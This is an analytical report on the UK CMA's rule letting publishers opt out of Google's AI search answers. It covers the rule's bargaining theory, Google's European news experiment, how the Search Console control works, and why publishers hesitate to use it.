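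Meredith put more faith in the CMA's powers. He told Digiday that it could demand information from Google and fine it up to 10% of global turnover for breaking the rule. At the revenue rate PPC Land reported, the maximum would be about $41 billion. Even if Google had only a 1% chance of being caught, the expected fine would be around $400 million, about twice Google's own estimate of what separate crawlers would cost each year. The CMA would be very unlikely to impose the maximum for a first breach, but deliberately ignoring opt-outs would still be a foolish risk.

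The threat of a fine is less useful if Google interprets the rule narrowly. Collins described in court an opt-out that worked as Google had designed it but covered less than publishers supposed. If that happened again, the CMA might have to rewrite the rule before it could punish anyone. It has a legal duty to keep the rule under review and can change it. The News Media Association had asked for an assurance that separate crawlers would be the next step if the controls failed, but the CMA's June decision does not give one.

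## Whether an opt-out helps publishers get paid

The CMA has not made Google pay for the content in its AI answers. It still expects the opt-out to help publishers get paid, because they can negotiate better if they can refuse to let Google use their content. That will probably be true for a few publishers whose pages Google can't easily replace. Most of the others would have to refuse together before Google had much reason to pay them.

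### The CMA's bargaining theory

A newspaper that wanted a fee for appearing in AI Overviews used to have only one threat, leaving Google Search, and Google knew that no newspaper could afford to do that. With an opt-out, the newspaper can keep its ordinary search listing and withhold its pages from the AI answers. Google should then offer a fee if doing without those pages would cost it more. The CMA said in June that the rule would put publishers in "a stronger position to negotiate content deals with Google".

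The CMA hopes publishers will reach payment deals with Google, but its rule does not require Google to pay them. In its final decision, the CMA said the rule aims to give publishers enough control, transparency and trust to make informed choices. It listed better bargaining among the benefits it expected as a result.

A simple bargaining model shows what the opt-out changes. Let L be the yearly income that a publisher would lose by withdrawing from AI answers, and G the yearly loss to Google. If they agree on a fee F instead, the publisher is better off than if it had withdrawn by L + F, and Google is better off by G − F. Bargaining theorists often assume that two equally patient sides split the gain from a deal equally. Setting L + F equal to G − F gives:

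F = (G − L) / 2

The publisher therefore gets a fee only if Google would lose more than the publisher would. Before the rule, one publisher expected to lose about £5 million a year without its unpaid search traffic, so Google would have had to value its pages at more than that. Now suppose, using invented figures, that opting out would cost the same publisher only £100,000. If Google would lose £300,000, the fee is £100,000. If Google would lose £60,000, there is no fee. The opt-out makes the publisher's loss much smaller but doesn't increase Google's.

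The formula also assumes that the publisher would withdraw if the talks failed. But sites are in the AI answers by default, and in the example the publisher would lose £100,000 by leaving. If Google refused to pay, the publisher would do better to stay in for nothing, and Google could guess this. A threat to leave is convincing only if the publisher would lose almost nothing by leaving, or cares enough about future negotiations to accept a loss now.

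The right to opt out page by page matters for payment because a magazine could withdraw its laboratory tests, whose loss might matter to Google, and leave its gift guides in the answers. The CMA reasoned that more publishers would use a page-level control, which would give Google a stronger incentive to make sure they benefited. However, it declined to require separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode, which several publishers had wanted as a bargaining tool. It thought separate controls would add complexity and saw no evidence that publishers needed them. The rule therefore gives a publisher no right to stay in AI Overviews for the exposure while withholding its content from AI Mode until Google pays.

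### Publishers' doubts in January

Sajeeda Merali, whose Professional Publishers Association represents about 250 media organisations, called the opt-out a major step forward. But she told Digiday that "without a clear model for licensing, the commercial imbalance remains". Even if Google were willing to pay, it would have to agree with publishers on what it was paying for. *When Search Eats the Web*, by Sylvain Peyronnet, describes several possibilities. Google could pay each time it crawled a page, at a price set by the publisher. It could pay in proportion to the new material a publisher produced, which would suit a daily newspaper better than a site with a valuable archive. Or it could divide a small payment among the sources of each answer according to how much each contributed.

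Tim Squirrell, head of strategy at the campaign group Foxglove, which had lobbied the CMA, worried that Google could keep its licence terms confidential. Google would then know what every publisher had accepted, while each publisher would know only its own offer. A regional newspaper that was offered £20,000 couldn't tell whether a similar paper got £5,000 or £200,000. Squirrell wanted the CMA to require transparent terms. That would help the regional paper, but it might make Google less generous to the first few publishers, since every later one could ask for the same. The final rule does not require licence terms to be disclosed.

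Owen Meredith of the News Media Association was disappointed that the CMA had put off a fair-payment rule for at least 12 months, and he asked the government to give the regulator enough resources to move faster. The law firm Macfarlanes noted in *The CMA's SMS investigations into Apple and Google* that the CMA had earlier planned work on both payment and other terms, and called its January package arguably less ambitious.

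According to Digiday, Google has also said that it will never pay for training, which it doesn't regard as a substitute for publishers' websites. Google complained to the CMA of free-riding by publishers who stay in grounding to keep their traffic but opt out of the training that makes AI products possible.

Publishers including the Financial Times and the BBC replied that their content was valuable for fine-tuning and that control over it would strengthen their bargaining position. The CMA agreed, but the final rule does not require Google to remove content it put into a model before the publisher opted out, so a publisher can withhold only what Google has not yet used. Grounding gives publishers more to bargain with because Google needs current text each time someone asks a question. If Google does pay publishers for AI answers, it will most likely pay for grounding.

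### Google's experiment without European news

There is little public evidence of how much Google would lose if publishers opted out. In the American search monopoly case, the plaintiffs argued that Google's bargaining power left publishers no real choice. Cohen and Davies recount that Judge Amit Mehta declined to order an opt-out in September 2025 because the plaintiffs had not given him enough factual basis for one. In the most relevant experiment, Google removed European news from its results for some users and measured the effect on its advertising income.

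In March 2025, Paul Liu, a director of economics at Google, reported the results of a randomised trial in Italy, Spain, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Denmark and Croatia (*EU 2025 Report on the value of news content*). From 14 November 2024 to 31 January 2025, Google hid 13,409 news domains from 1% of users in Search, the Discover feed and Google News. Another 1% saw the usual results. Each user stayed in the same group throughout, so the trial could pick up gradual changes in habit. Google had earlier run a trial with no change to check that the two groups were alike. It also confirmed that clicks to the hidden sites fell by at least 96%.

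| Last four weeks of the trial | Change without European news | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Daily users of web search | −0.77% | −0.97% to −0.58% |
| Search ad revenue | +0.02% | −0.48% to +0.52% |
| Daily users of Discover | −5.47% | −5.77% to −5.16% |
| Discover ad revenue | −2.03% | −3.16% to −0.91% |
| Ad revenue across Google, weighted by profit margin | −0.03% | −0.49% to +0.43% |

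Search lost a few users but no measurable revenue. Liu's explanation is that people got some of their news elsewhere but kept using Google to search for things to buy, and those searches bring in the advertising money. The interval still includes a loss of up to £4.8 million a year for every £1 billion of Search advertising, which would be about £360 per site if shared equally among 13,409 sites.

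Google had an obvious interest in this result. It had said in 2024 that it would study the economic value of news "to guide future negotiations" with French publishers. The advertising commentator Alan Chapell called the trial "simply part of a larger negotiating strategy", PPC Land (2025) reported, and doubted that many publishers or regulators would find it credible. He added that a company able to make its service worse without losing revenue has a harder time denying that it is a monopoly. That point is a good reason not to treat the result as a measure of the value of news to the public. But the bargaining theory depends on what Google would lose. If Google loses little because its users have nowhere better to go, publishers still have little to bargain with.

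The trial was well designed, but it tested ordinary links, which is its main weakness as evidence about the opt-out. An AI answer might depend on news more than a list of links does, since Google can't summarise an event accurately without somebody's report of it. Google also introduced AI Overviews partly to stop people from moving to chatbots such as ChatGPT, and users who left because of poor answers might also do the searches that Google profits from elsewhere. The trial's eleven weeks were too short to measure that. In a white paper, ICLE, an American law and economics centre, finds little consistent evidence from the earlier disputes over news links that aggregators took a free ride on publishers' work, but notes that early studies of AI Overviews show a measurable loss of traffic.

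However, the trial removed thousands of publishers at once, a far bigger change than one publisher opting out. It also left news from outside the European Economic Area in place, so Google could substitute it for Spanish newspapers. Infobae, an Argentine news site, was among the biggest gainers of clicks, along with YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia.

Discover is the exception in the table. It was still gradually losing users when the trial ended, and Liu estimated that the loss would have leveled off at about 7.3%. In Belgium and Denmark, Discover's revenue fell by 9% to 10%. But Discover brings in only a small part of Google's income, and a publisher that opts out of AI summaries there keeps its articles in the feed.

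### Publishers that Google can't easily replace

The trial treated news as a single block, so it can't show what a specialist source is worth. Cohen and Davies expect opt-outs to do the most damage to answers on niche subjects, where a few sites often hold the most reliable information. Consistent with this, Fan and colleagues (2025), cited in *When Search Eats the Web*, found that when major publishers opted out, AI models kept their general knowledge but got worse in specialised fields. That study looked at crawling for training data. A search engine that grounds its answers in live pages may find other sources more easily, so the finding is only suggestive for AI Overviews.

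Peyronnet's own model predicts which publishers would leave. A publisher of quality θ, on a scale from 0 to 1, stays open to the AI system as long as

r(1 − e)θ ≥ ωθ − κ

The left side is the publisher's income from search visitors, where r is the income per unit of quality and e is the share of each page's value that the AI system keeps. The right side is what the publisher could earn from subscriptions, licences and direct readers (ω per unit of quality), minus a fixed cost of opting out (κ). Because that cost is the same for every publisher, the highest-quality publishers opt out first, once e rises above 1 − (ω − κ)/r.

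In Peyronnet's numerical example, a top publisher's page is worth 1, the publisher could earn 0.6 elsewhere, and opting out costs 0.3, so nobody leaves until the AI system keeps 70% of a page's value. If a new control cut the cost of opting out to 0.1, the best publishers would start to leave at 50%. An easier opt-out should therefore give Google an earlier reason to treat good publishers better. The numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on better publishers being able to earn more elsewhere.

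Peyronnet still thinks a lone publisher's threat to withdraw is weak, because one publisher adds so little to the sources Google can draw on. Suppose an answer is worth 12p to Google and any one of three travel guides would be enough to support it. Google loses nothing if one guide withdraws, so that guide can't demand a fee, but Google loses the whole 12p if all three do. Peyronnet suggests sharing payments by the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each guide adds over every order in which the three could join. Each guide would get 4p, whereas a guide bargaining alone would get nothing.

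Peyronnet proposes a collective body that would negotiate for many publishers and could withdraw them together. Google already deals with such bodies in the EU, where a 2019 copyright directive gave press publishers rights over longer previews of their work. Liu reports that Google has licensing agreements with individual publishers and collecting societies covering more than 4,400 publications in 24 countries. So Google will sign licences with publishers when the law gives it a reason to. Britain did not adopt the directive, and the CMA's rule gives each publisher a right to refuse but does not set up a body to negotiate for them all.

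### Cohen and Davies's objection

In an article for the *Journal of European Competition Law & Practice*, Spencer Cohen and Todd Davies argue that the CMA is trying to solve the wrong problem. They blame publishers' losses on AI Overviews themselves and say that a competition remedy should match the harm. An opt-out lets publishers withhold their content, but the harm they have suffered is a loss of readers. Davies worked at Google until 2022, but the pair propose one remedy that the company would be unlikely to welcome, an order to withdraw AI Overviews.

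They also argue that the opt-out gives publishers no meaningful choice. Drawing on the philosopher Joseph Raz, they say an extra option adds to someone's freedom only if it is worth having. The CMA's option lets publishers stay in Search while rivals get the links in the Overview. They say publishers have no financial reason to choose this without a licence fee, and call it "an act of commercial self-sabotage".

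Their best example is a subscription newspaper that spends years exposing a politician's wrongdoing. The newspaper has opted out, so Google's Overview cites rivals that have rewritten the story. The newspaper gets no credit, and Google gets the facts without paying, as it would have if the newspaper had stayed in. This is a serious problem for the bargaining theory, because the most expensive journalism may lose its bargaining value within hours of publication.

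The claim that opting out is self-sabotage is weaker because it relies on Seer Interactive's comparison of cited and uncited brands, which can't show what a site would lose by opting out. The paper also wrongly describes Google-Extended as a setting that removes a site from Search, but its case against the new opt-out doesn't depend on this.

The best reply to Cohen and Davies is that a right to refuse can be valuable even if few publishers use it. A trade union that seldom strikes can still win a pay rise because the employer knows it could strike. Similarly, a publisher with pages that Google needs could withdraw only those pages, at little cost to itself, and ask for a fee to restore them. It could not do that without an opt-out. This argument holds for a publisher of product tests or specialist data, but Cohen and Davies are probably right about general news sites whose stories appear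 elsewhere within the hour.

They would want a licence fee as a minimum, but they expect any agreed fee to be lower than the income publishers have lost. The formula above supports this, since the fee depends on what each side would lose from an opt-out and not on the clicks already lost to the Overview. Full compensation might not be very expensive. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, websites lost about 2,300 clicks for every 10,000 searches with an Overview. If sites earn £20 per thousand visits, those clicks are worth £46, or less than half a penny per Overview. But a publisher bargaining alone cannot make Google pay that amount.

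A fee would not bring readers back either, and Cohen and Davies fear it would make publishers dependent on Google for money as well as traffic. They add that the EU's copyright directive gave publishers the right to refuse permission or demand a fee, but that Google's stronger bargaining position undermined that right.

### The CMA's position since June

In its final decision, the CMA acknowledged the concern that publishers might feel unable to opt out, but still expected the rule to reduce the imbalance of power. DMG Media and the consumer group Which? had asked it to speed up work on fair terms. The CMA promised only to monitor whether publishers were being paid fairly and to bring forward further measures "if needed".

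In its decision, the CMA did not expect opt-outs from training within Search to harm Google's AI much, partly because Google has a large index and could pay for content to make up for any losses. This helped to show that the rule was proportionate, but it fits poorly with the bargaining theory, because Google has less reason to pay publishers if it can manage well enough with what it already has.

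Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, went slightly further in a letter on 13 July to Baroness Keeley, who chairs the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. She wrote that if the rule did not secure a fair exchange of value, the CMA would "stand ready to bring forward further measures, including work on payment for content". She did not give a date or a test for deciding what was fair.

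The CMA plans to treat deals between Google and publishers as one sign that Google has more reason to pay. It can use its legal powers to see the terms, which partly addresses Squirrell's concern about secrecy, though publishers still would not see them. The number of deals alone would be weak evidence, because Google might sign a few large newspapers to keep good relations with the regulator and leave thousands of smaller sites no better off. Fees paid to specialist publishers after they had withdrawn their pages would be much better evidence that an opt-out helps publishers get paid.

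Most of the rule took effect on 3 December 2026, but Google has until March 2027 to provide the page-by-page control that much of the bargaining theory depends on. The CMA did not say when its 12-month wait before deciding on payment began. If the wait began in January 2026, it will end before publishers have that control. If it began in December, the CMA will not decide until the end of 2027. The opt-out rule took effect ten months after it was proposed, so on the same timetable a payment rule proposed then would not apply before the autumn of 2028.

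## The rule and the control that followed

The CMA imposed its final rule on 3 June 2026, and Google began testing a switch for site owners the same day. The final rule gave publishers more than the January draft on AI training and page-by-page choice, but the CMA loosened some of the wording on attribution. By 31 August, Google had given the switch to every website, three months before most of the rule took effect. The switch works for whole sites and folders, and Google has until March 2027 to offer a choice for single pages.

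### The final rule

The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* sets out the rule in nine paragraphs. Google must give publishers "effective controls" to withhold their content from both training and grounding, in its AI search features and in products outside Search such as Gemini. The January draft had covered training only outside Search.

Publishers won this change partly by arguing that Google could get around an opt-out from grounding by fine-tuning its models on the same pages. In later talks, Google confirmed to the CMA that it could keep withheld pages out of fine-tuning and said it did not expect to need another control. Publishers can use Google-Extended, the robots.txt setting that already covered training for Gemini. The PPA, the magazine publishers' association, welcomed the decisions on fine-tuning and page-level control but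 said the CMA had not adopted other key recommendations.

Because the rule doesn't apply to pages that a model has already learned from, a publisher that opts out of training now may gain little until Google trains new models. Google and the CMA could also disagree about which models the rule covers. Google's assurance applied to models used "exclusively" to write AI answers, while the CMA's text covers "the models used to generate responses". Google had earlier said that the same tuned models also help it rank pages. If Google tuned a shared model on withheld pages, the CMA would probably treat that as a breach, but Google could contest it.

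Google-Extended also combines training with grounding in the Gemini app, so a newspaper that wants Gemini to cite it must let Google train on its articles. Many publishers had asked for separate controls. The CMA replied that it had seen no evidence that these were necessary, and that too many settings within Search could make it harder for publishers to choose.

The CMA moved the requirement for page-level control from its guidance notes into the rule, so Google can't comply by offering something coarser. Guardian Media Group and the News Media Association had suggested a tag in a page's code, like those that Google already reads. Google accepted that page-level control was feasible, but told the CMA that making it automatable or fast-acting would be disproportionate. The CMA responded by requiring controls that work "effectively and efficiently". A newspaper that publishes hundreds of articles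 a day could hardly set the control for each one by hand, so much depends on how the CMA interprets those words. The CMA promises in its *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* to reconsider the requirement if the industry adopts a different standard.

The CMA still expects the controls to cover future AI products, and it now wants Google to extend them to each product during development, because training happens before release. Chan (2026) reported in *Google forced to allow news sites to opt out of AI scraping* that the rule would also apply to the changes Google announced in May, which build AI further into Search.

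A publisher is now anyone who puts content on the web. The CMA considered this wide definition fairer because, under a narrower one, a site that could not opt out might gain traffic from a rival that did. Most of Google's duties apply only to answers it shows to people in the UK, so a recipe blogger in Ohio can use the rule to keep her recipes out of AI answers in Leeds, but not in Cleveland. The CMA would let Google rely on the location that a person's device reports.

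The ban on penalising publishers for opting out has no such geographical limit. The CMA added it in this form because publishers might fear that Google would punish a British opt-out by lowering their rankings abroad. The protections for ranking and snippets are otherwise much as they were in the draft.

The rule still allows Google to promote the benefits of staying in AI search and to negotiate with publishers over whether they use the controls. Google could therefore pay a magazine to keep its product tests in AI Overviews.

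### Attribution

As in the draft, Google must take "reasonable steps" to credit publishers in its AI answers. Many respondents had wanted the CMA to be more specific, for instance by requiring prominent credit or a minimum standard. Google argued that the draft's phrase "significant contribution" was hard to apply and might force it to show dozens of irrelevant sources. The CMA dropped the phrase but kept the allowance for design and variety of sources. Users must have "a clear means to access" the publisher's content.

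The rule leaves much to Google's judgement. The button that reveals the hidden sources in an AI Overview might count as a clear means of access. The CMA sets no minimum number of visible links, so a publisher would find it hard to prove a breach from the layout alone.

The CMA also removed its request for figures on the accuracy of AI answers. It reasoned that only Google would have to publish them, so nobody could compare them with competing services' figures. Google must instead explain how it measures accuracy and deals with errors. It must also tell publishers how to report missing or incorrect credit, but the CMA decided against a formal complaints procedure because Google might have to handle complaints from many sites.

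### Deadlines and the position in December

Most duties took effect on 3 December 2026, six months after the CMA imposed the rule. Google had introduced much of what the rule required by then, but outsiders can't check all of it. The table gives the position on 5 December.

| Duty | In force from | What Google has done |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-out from grounding in Search, by folder | 3 December 2026 | Available worldwide since 31 August |
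| Opt-out from training and fine-tuning | 3 December 2026 | Directs publishers to Google-Extended; outsiders can't see whether its systems obey |
| Figures for appearances and clicks | 3 December 2026 | Appearances since June, clicks since 1 December |
| A way for sites to identify visits from AI features | 3 December 2026 | Unclear |
| Clear and accurate attribution | 3 December 2026 | More links within answers, added by June |
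| No penalty for opting out | 3 December 2026 | Says that it does not use the choice as a ranking signal |
| Opt-out from grounding in Search, by page | 3 March 2027 | Not yet due |

The click figures began to arrive two days before the deadline (Schwartz, 2026, *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*). They combine clicks from AI Overviews and AI Mode, which the CMA allows.

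The CMA also wants Google to meet a separate duty to mark visits from AI features, so that publishers can follow them in their own records. A shop could then see whether those visitors buy anything, and a newspaper whether they subscribe. The CMA preferred this to a quality score calculated by Google, since publishers would trust their own measurements more. The CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026), a short summary from August, lists this referral data separately from the click figures. Schwartz described new data on clicks, topics and a site's share of appearances, but did not mention marked visits. Google may have introduced the marking without much publicity, or may be late in doing so.

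The CMA does not appear to have said publicly since 3 December whether Google is complying. Google's first compliance report is due on 3 January 2027 and will cover 3 June to 3 December. Only the last day of that period falls after the rule took effect, so the report will mostly describe preparations. A second report, due on 3 July 2027, will cover the next six months, including the first three months of page-level control. Reports will then be annual, and the rule will last until 10 October 2030 unless the CMA changes or extends it.

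The CMA's *Notice under section 84(3) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* lists what the reports must contain. Google has to explain how it tests that each control works and what it did about any concerns publishers raised. It must also supply usage data, such as how many publishers use each control and on how many sites or pages. A senior officer at Google must declare that they have taken reasonable steps to check that the report is complete and accurate.

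The usage figures would show how far the January poll was from actual behaviour, but Google will send the full report to the CMA in confidence. The CMA expects to make Google publish a summary or an edited version, and will decide later what the published version must include. Publishers may therefore not learn how many sites have opted out until well after 3 January, if at all.

### How the control works

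Google put the Search generative AI control in the settings of Search Console, where an owner manages a site as one or more "properties". A property can be a whole domain, a subdomain or a folder. For each one, Google offers three choices:

- **Include**, the default, lets Google use the content for grounding and link to it in AI search features.
- **Exclude** removes both the content and the links.
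- **Inherit** copies the choice made for a larger part of the site, and is the default for any property that sits inside another.

An owner who excludes a site removes it from AI Overviews, AI Mode and AI Overviews in Discover together. The three choices don't distinguish between countries either, so a British newspaper that opts out presumably disappears from Google's AI answers in America as well, although the CMA's rule covers only answers in the UK.

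Google still lists an excluded site in ordinary search and says the choice does not affect ranking or inclusion there. The site's articles can also still appear in the Discover feed, without the AI summaries. The control does not change any agreement to take part in Google Ads or Merchant Center, which shops use to send Google their product listings. Products from a shop's Merchant Center listings might therefore still appear in an AI answer even if the shop has excluded its website.

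Google can also keep using an excluded site's pages to help Search understand language in users' queries and on other websites. The control doesn't stop AI training, for which Google refers site owners to Google-Extended. A publisher that wants to withhold its work from both AI answers and AI training has to change a setting in Search Console and add an instruction to robots.txt. A publisher that changes only the Search Console setting could easily believe it has opted out of training too.

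Google warns that other sites' content will stay in the AI features and "may appear similar to yours". If a newspaper sells its restaurant reviews to a travel site that has not opted out, Google can use the travel site's copies. The newspaper's own setting in Search Console has no effect on those copies, so the newspaper would have to address their use in its contract with the travel site.

Exclusion generally takes a few days after an owner changes the setting. Google says most content disappears within one or two days of the control going live, but copies stored in its systems can take longer to clear. The control usually works much faster than the older page tags, but it is still too slow for an editor who notices an hour after publication that Google is summarising an exclusive badly. Excluding a folder before publishing in it should avoid that problem.

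### A newspaper that excludes only its reviews

Suppose a newspaper wants to keep its reviews out of AI answers but leave the rest of its journalism in. Its Search Console property for the whole domain is set to include, and all its reviews are in one folder. The property's owner adds that folder as a separate property, which at first inherits the site's setting, and then sets it to exclude.

That choice now applies to everything in the reviews folder, including the subfolders for films, restaurants and kitchen appliances. News and sport are outside the folder, so they stay in the AI answers. Each part of a site follows the choice made for the nearest larger part that has one, so the film reviews now follow the reviews folder instead of the whole domain.

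The newspaper might earn commission when readers buy appliances through its links, and decide that it wants those reviews to appear after all. It can add the appliances subfolder as a third property and set it to include. The result would be:

| Part of the site | Setting | In AI answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Whole domain | Include | Yes |
| News and sport | Inherit from the domain | Yes |
| Reviews folder | Exclude | No |
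| Film and restaurant reviews | Inherit from the reviews folder | No |
| Appliance reviews | Include | Yes |

These exceptions stay in place when the publisher later changes the setting for the whole site. If the publisher decided next year to leave AI answers entirely and set the domain to exclude, the appliance reviews would stay included until someone changed their setting too. A large newspaper with many properties would be wise to keep a list of its exceptions.

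An owner can also miss some pages by registering the wrong form of a folder's address. For folders, Google treats addresses with and without "www" as different, and secure addresses as different from older, unencrypted ones. If the owner registered the folder under its "www" address but Google had indexed some reviews without it, those reviews would still follow the whole domain's setting and stay in the AI answers. The same would happen to copies on a separate mobile site. Putting the reviews on their own subdomain would be more reliable, because a single property can cover every version of a subdomain's addresses, but moving thousands of old pages would be a lot of work.

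Even if a newspaper excludes its reviews folder, Google can still use a news article outside it that mentions the paper's critic gave a film one star. The control also depends on how the newspaper organises its site. Many papers file articles by date or subject, with reviews and news in the same folder, and would have to wait for page-level control to exclude only the reviews.

### The rollout

Google began testing the control on 3 June with a limited group of site owners in the UK. By Google's count, AI Overviews then had more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode more than one billion. Google promised to extend the control worldwide after testing, but gave no date.

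Site owners could apparently choose whether to opt out two weeks before Google acted on their choice. Digital Applied's *GSC AI Reports* (2026) gives 17 June as the date when opt-outs would take effect. That date is likely but not certain, because Digital Applied is a marketing agency that was writing eleven days earlier, and Google's announcement did not mention the date.

By 23 June, some people in the United States and Switzerland could see Google's new report on how often their sites appeared in AI answers, according to posts collected by Search Engine Roundtable. Google had launched the report alongside the control, but seeing the report didn't prove that an owner had the control. Access widened in July, but late that month Google still described the control as available only to some owners. Google finished extending both to all websites on 31 August (Search Engine Roundtable, *Global*,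 2026).

The CMA had no power to make Google offer the control outside the UK. It had suggested in its decision that offering it more widely might save Google the cost of running a separate UK system. The European Commission was also investigating Google's use of publishers' content, which gave the company another reason not to limit the control to the UK.

### January's hopes and forecasts

Paul Bannister of Raptive predicted in January that Google would delay and then comply in a "ham-fisted" way. He was largely wrong about the delay, since Google started its test on the day the CMA imposed the rule and finished the rollout three months early. In his defense, Google had considered such controls in April 2024 and did nothing until a regulator stepped in. It also asked for extra time on page-level control, and provided click figures only in the last week before they were due.

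Bannister's forecast about the quality of Google's compliance is harder to judge. The control is simple to use and quicker than the older tags. It offers only a single choice covering all AI search features, but the CMA had decided not to require separate choices. The page-level control will be a better test, because Google resisted it and has considerable freedom over its design. If publishers can apply it automatically to thousands of pages, he will have been too pessimistic.

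| Hope or forecast in January | Result by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An opt-out that doesn't lower a site's ordinary ranking | Available. Google says it doesn't use the choice in ranking, and the CMA bans deliberate penalties but tolerates indirect effects |
| A choice for each page | Due by 3 March 2027. Owners can already choose by folder |
| Separate crawlers for Search and AI | The CMA rejected them as costlier and no more effective |
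| Payment for content in AI answers | The CMA doesn't require it, and promises further measures only if needed |
| Bannister's forecast of delay and grudging compliance | Mostly wrong about the main control, which came early. Open on page-level control |

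## Why publishers hesitate to use the control

By the end of August, publishers had a switch that removed their pages from Google's AI answers without affecting their ordinary listings. Most of those who spoke to the trade press in June had expected hardly anyone to use it. Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use*, which appeared a week after the CMA's ruling, collected their reasons. They complained mainly that they couldn't see how many clicks they would lose. They also disliked being included by default and having one setting for several features. Google began to supply click figures on 1 December, so some of the June complaints are now out of date.

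### Six months without click figures

In January, Sajeeda Merali of the magazine publishers' association asked for a system that publishers could audit. By June, publishers were asking for more basic information. Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) describes the AI search reports that the company launched alongside the control. They showed how often a site's pages appeared in AI features, broken down by page, country, device and date, but left out clicks and the queries people had typed.

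The number of appearances alone gives a publisher little idea of how many visits it would lose by opting out. If a newspaper's links appear 100,000 times in AI answers, it gets 200 visits at a click rate of 0.2% and 2,000 at 2%, but the June reports would have looked the same in both cases.

Stuart Forrest, who used to run audience development at the magazine group Bauer, told Digiday that without click data publishers couldn't tell whether AI search was hurting them. Phil Andraos, general manager of Reuters Digital, said that with better data "we could make that decision very quickly". Without it, he expected a slower evaluation, probably with some testing. Thomas Lue Lytzen of the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet thought many publishers would stay in AI search simply because they feared the unknown.

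Search Engine Journal's *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out, But Not The Data* pointed out in June that the notes to the CMA's rule already called for clicks and click-through rates, but that Google had until December to supply them. Some people suspected Google was holding back bad news. The head of SEO at a large lifestyle publisher told Digiday that click figures would contradict Google's claim that AI Overviews are good for publishers.

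Google did publish one figure in July, when Nick Fox of Google said that AI features in Search sent billions of clicks to websites every week. Nobody outside the company could check that figure, according to *Google Puts A Number On AI Search Clicks, Without The Data* (Southern, 2026). It is also less impressive than it sounds, because Google had said in June that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users, so two billion clicks a week would be less than one per user.

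Southern reported in *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline* (2026) that on 2 November, a month before the deadline, Google still had nothing to announce about AI click reporting. By then, site owners around the world had been able to opt out for three months without seeing how many clicks they might lose.

### What the December figures add

The new reports give clicks and click-through rates for AI features but still omit individual queries. Google groups the queries into topics and says many are so unusual that showing them would breach its privacy standards (Schwartz, 2026, *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*).

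Google released the figures with a new claim that half of the sites that appear in its AI features every day get a higher click-through rate there than from Search overall. The claim made Schwartz chuckle. Even if it is right, it is weak evidence that AI answers are good for those sites. The overall rate includes listings far down the page that few people click, and ordinary listings that get fewer clicks because an Overview sits above them. A site could therefore lose a third of its visitors to AI answers and still have a higher click-through rate inside them than outside.

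Steven Wilson-Beales, who writes a newsletter for publishers, checked the figures on several sites on the day they arrived. He reports in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found* (2026) that most of the sites did not match Google's claim, though he warns that they aren't a fair sample of the web. AI features brought "a noticeable minority" of search clicks on the typical site. Between the two periods he compared, AI impressions rose on every site while click-through rates fell on most. In Discover, AI features made up a large part of most publishers' visibility but a much smaller part of their clicks.

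So the lifestyle publisher's SEO chief was only partly right. The rates were mostly low, but many publishers could not safely ignore a noticeable minority of search clicks.

Wilson-Beales also draws a distinction that matters a good deal to anyone deciding whether to leave. The clicks in the report are those a site puts at risk by opting out, and the number it would actually lose could be different. If E is the number of clicks from AI features and R is the number of extra clicks that its ordinary links would get after it left, then

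net loss = E − R

Google now reports E, but publishers can't read R from a dashboard because R depends on what people do when the site is missing from the answer. R could be negative if seeing a site in the Overview makes people more likely to click its ordinary link.

### Inclusion by default

Forrest thought the default was wrong whatever the data showed. He told Digiday that with an opt-in, it would be Google's job to persuade publishers to take part. Under the present arrangement, publishers have to find out for themselves whether leaving would be better.

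Will Hayter, the CMA's executive director for digital markets, told Press Gazette that people were making too much of the choice between an opt-in and an opt-out. He said Google could in principle comply with either, and that it was up to Google to propose one. He is right about the rule, which requires effective controls but doesn't set a default. But Google was never likely to choose an opt-in, because that would leave it with fewer sources.

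The default probably matters more than Hayter allowed, because most of the clicks that publishers have lost would return only if the Overview itself disappeared, and no publisher can remove it alone. With an opt-in, every site would start outside the AI answers. Google would need to recruit enough sites to write an answer at all, and it might have to offer them better links or money. Millions of small sites are now included because their owners never open Search Console, and under an opt-in they would stay out for the same reason.

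However, sites that compete for visitors might not stay out of AI answers for long under an opt-in. The first travel guide to join would have the only links in the answer, so its rivals would have a reason to follow, just as publishers now have a reason not to opt out. An opt-in would also exclude useful pages, such as a village surgery's, whose owners don't object to AI answers but have no time to change a setting. Forrest's proposal would improve publishers' bargaining position most on subjects where Google needs a few particular sources, and the publishers of those sources already gain the most from an opt-out.

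### One switch for several features

Paul Bannister of Raptive, who had predicted in January that Google would comply grudgingly, told Digiday that the control was "nonsensical" and that he doubted anyone would use it. He compared it to a light switch that leaves the power plant running. He wanted a way for publishers to stop Google's AI from drawing on their sites when it writes answers, and a guaranteed way to refuse training. The control does the first, since Google can't ground an answer in an excluded page, and the rule now covers training through Google-Extended. His remaining objection is that publishers have to trust Google to honor their choices.

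The stronger objection is that one switch controls several AI features. A site can't leave AI Mode and stay in AI Overviews, and the switch also covers AI summaries in Discover. Chris Dicker, chief executive of Candr Media Group, feared that Google would eventually put all of Discover under the same switch, "knowing full well" that many publishers could not afford to opt out.

Google could get close to this result without changing the setting. It is adding AI summaries and clusters of stories to Discover, and a site that opts out gets no link in them. The more of the feed they take up, the more a site loses by opting out. Shehata (2026), the founder of NewzDash, which tracks news publishers' visibility in search, writes in *Top Stories in AI Overviews* that Discover supplies 70% or more of Google traffic for many of the company's clients. The December figures suggest that the AI part of Discover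 brings few clicks so far, so the danger is mostly in the future.

Publishers have reason to expect the AI features to grow. About 80 large publishers met Google's search executives at a private briefing after the company's developer conference in May. Someone asked why publishers should keep creating content for a platform that wanted to be "the destination rather than the highway", and an executive who attended told Digiday that they got no clear answer.

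### Top Stories inside AI Overviews

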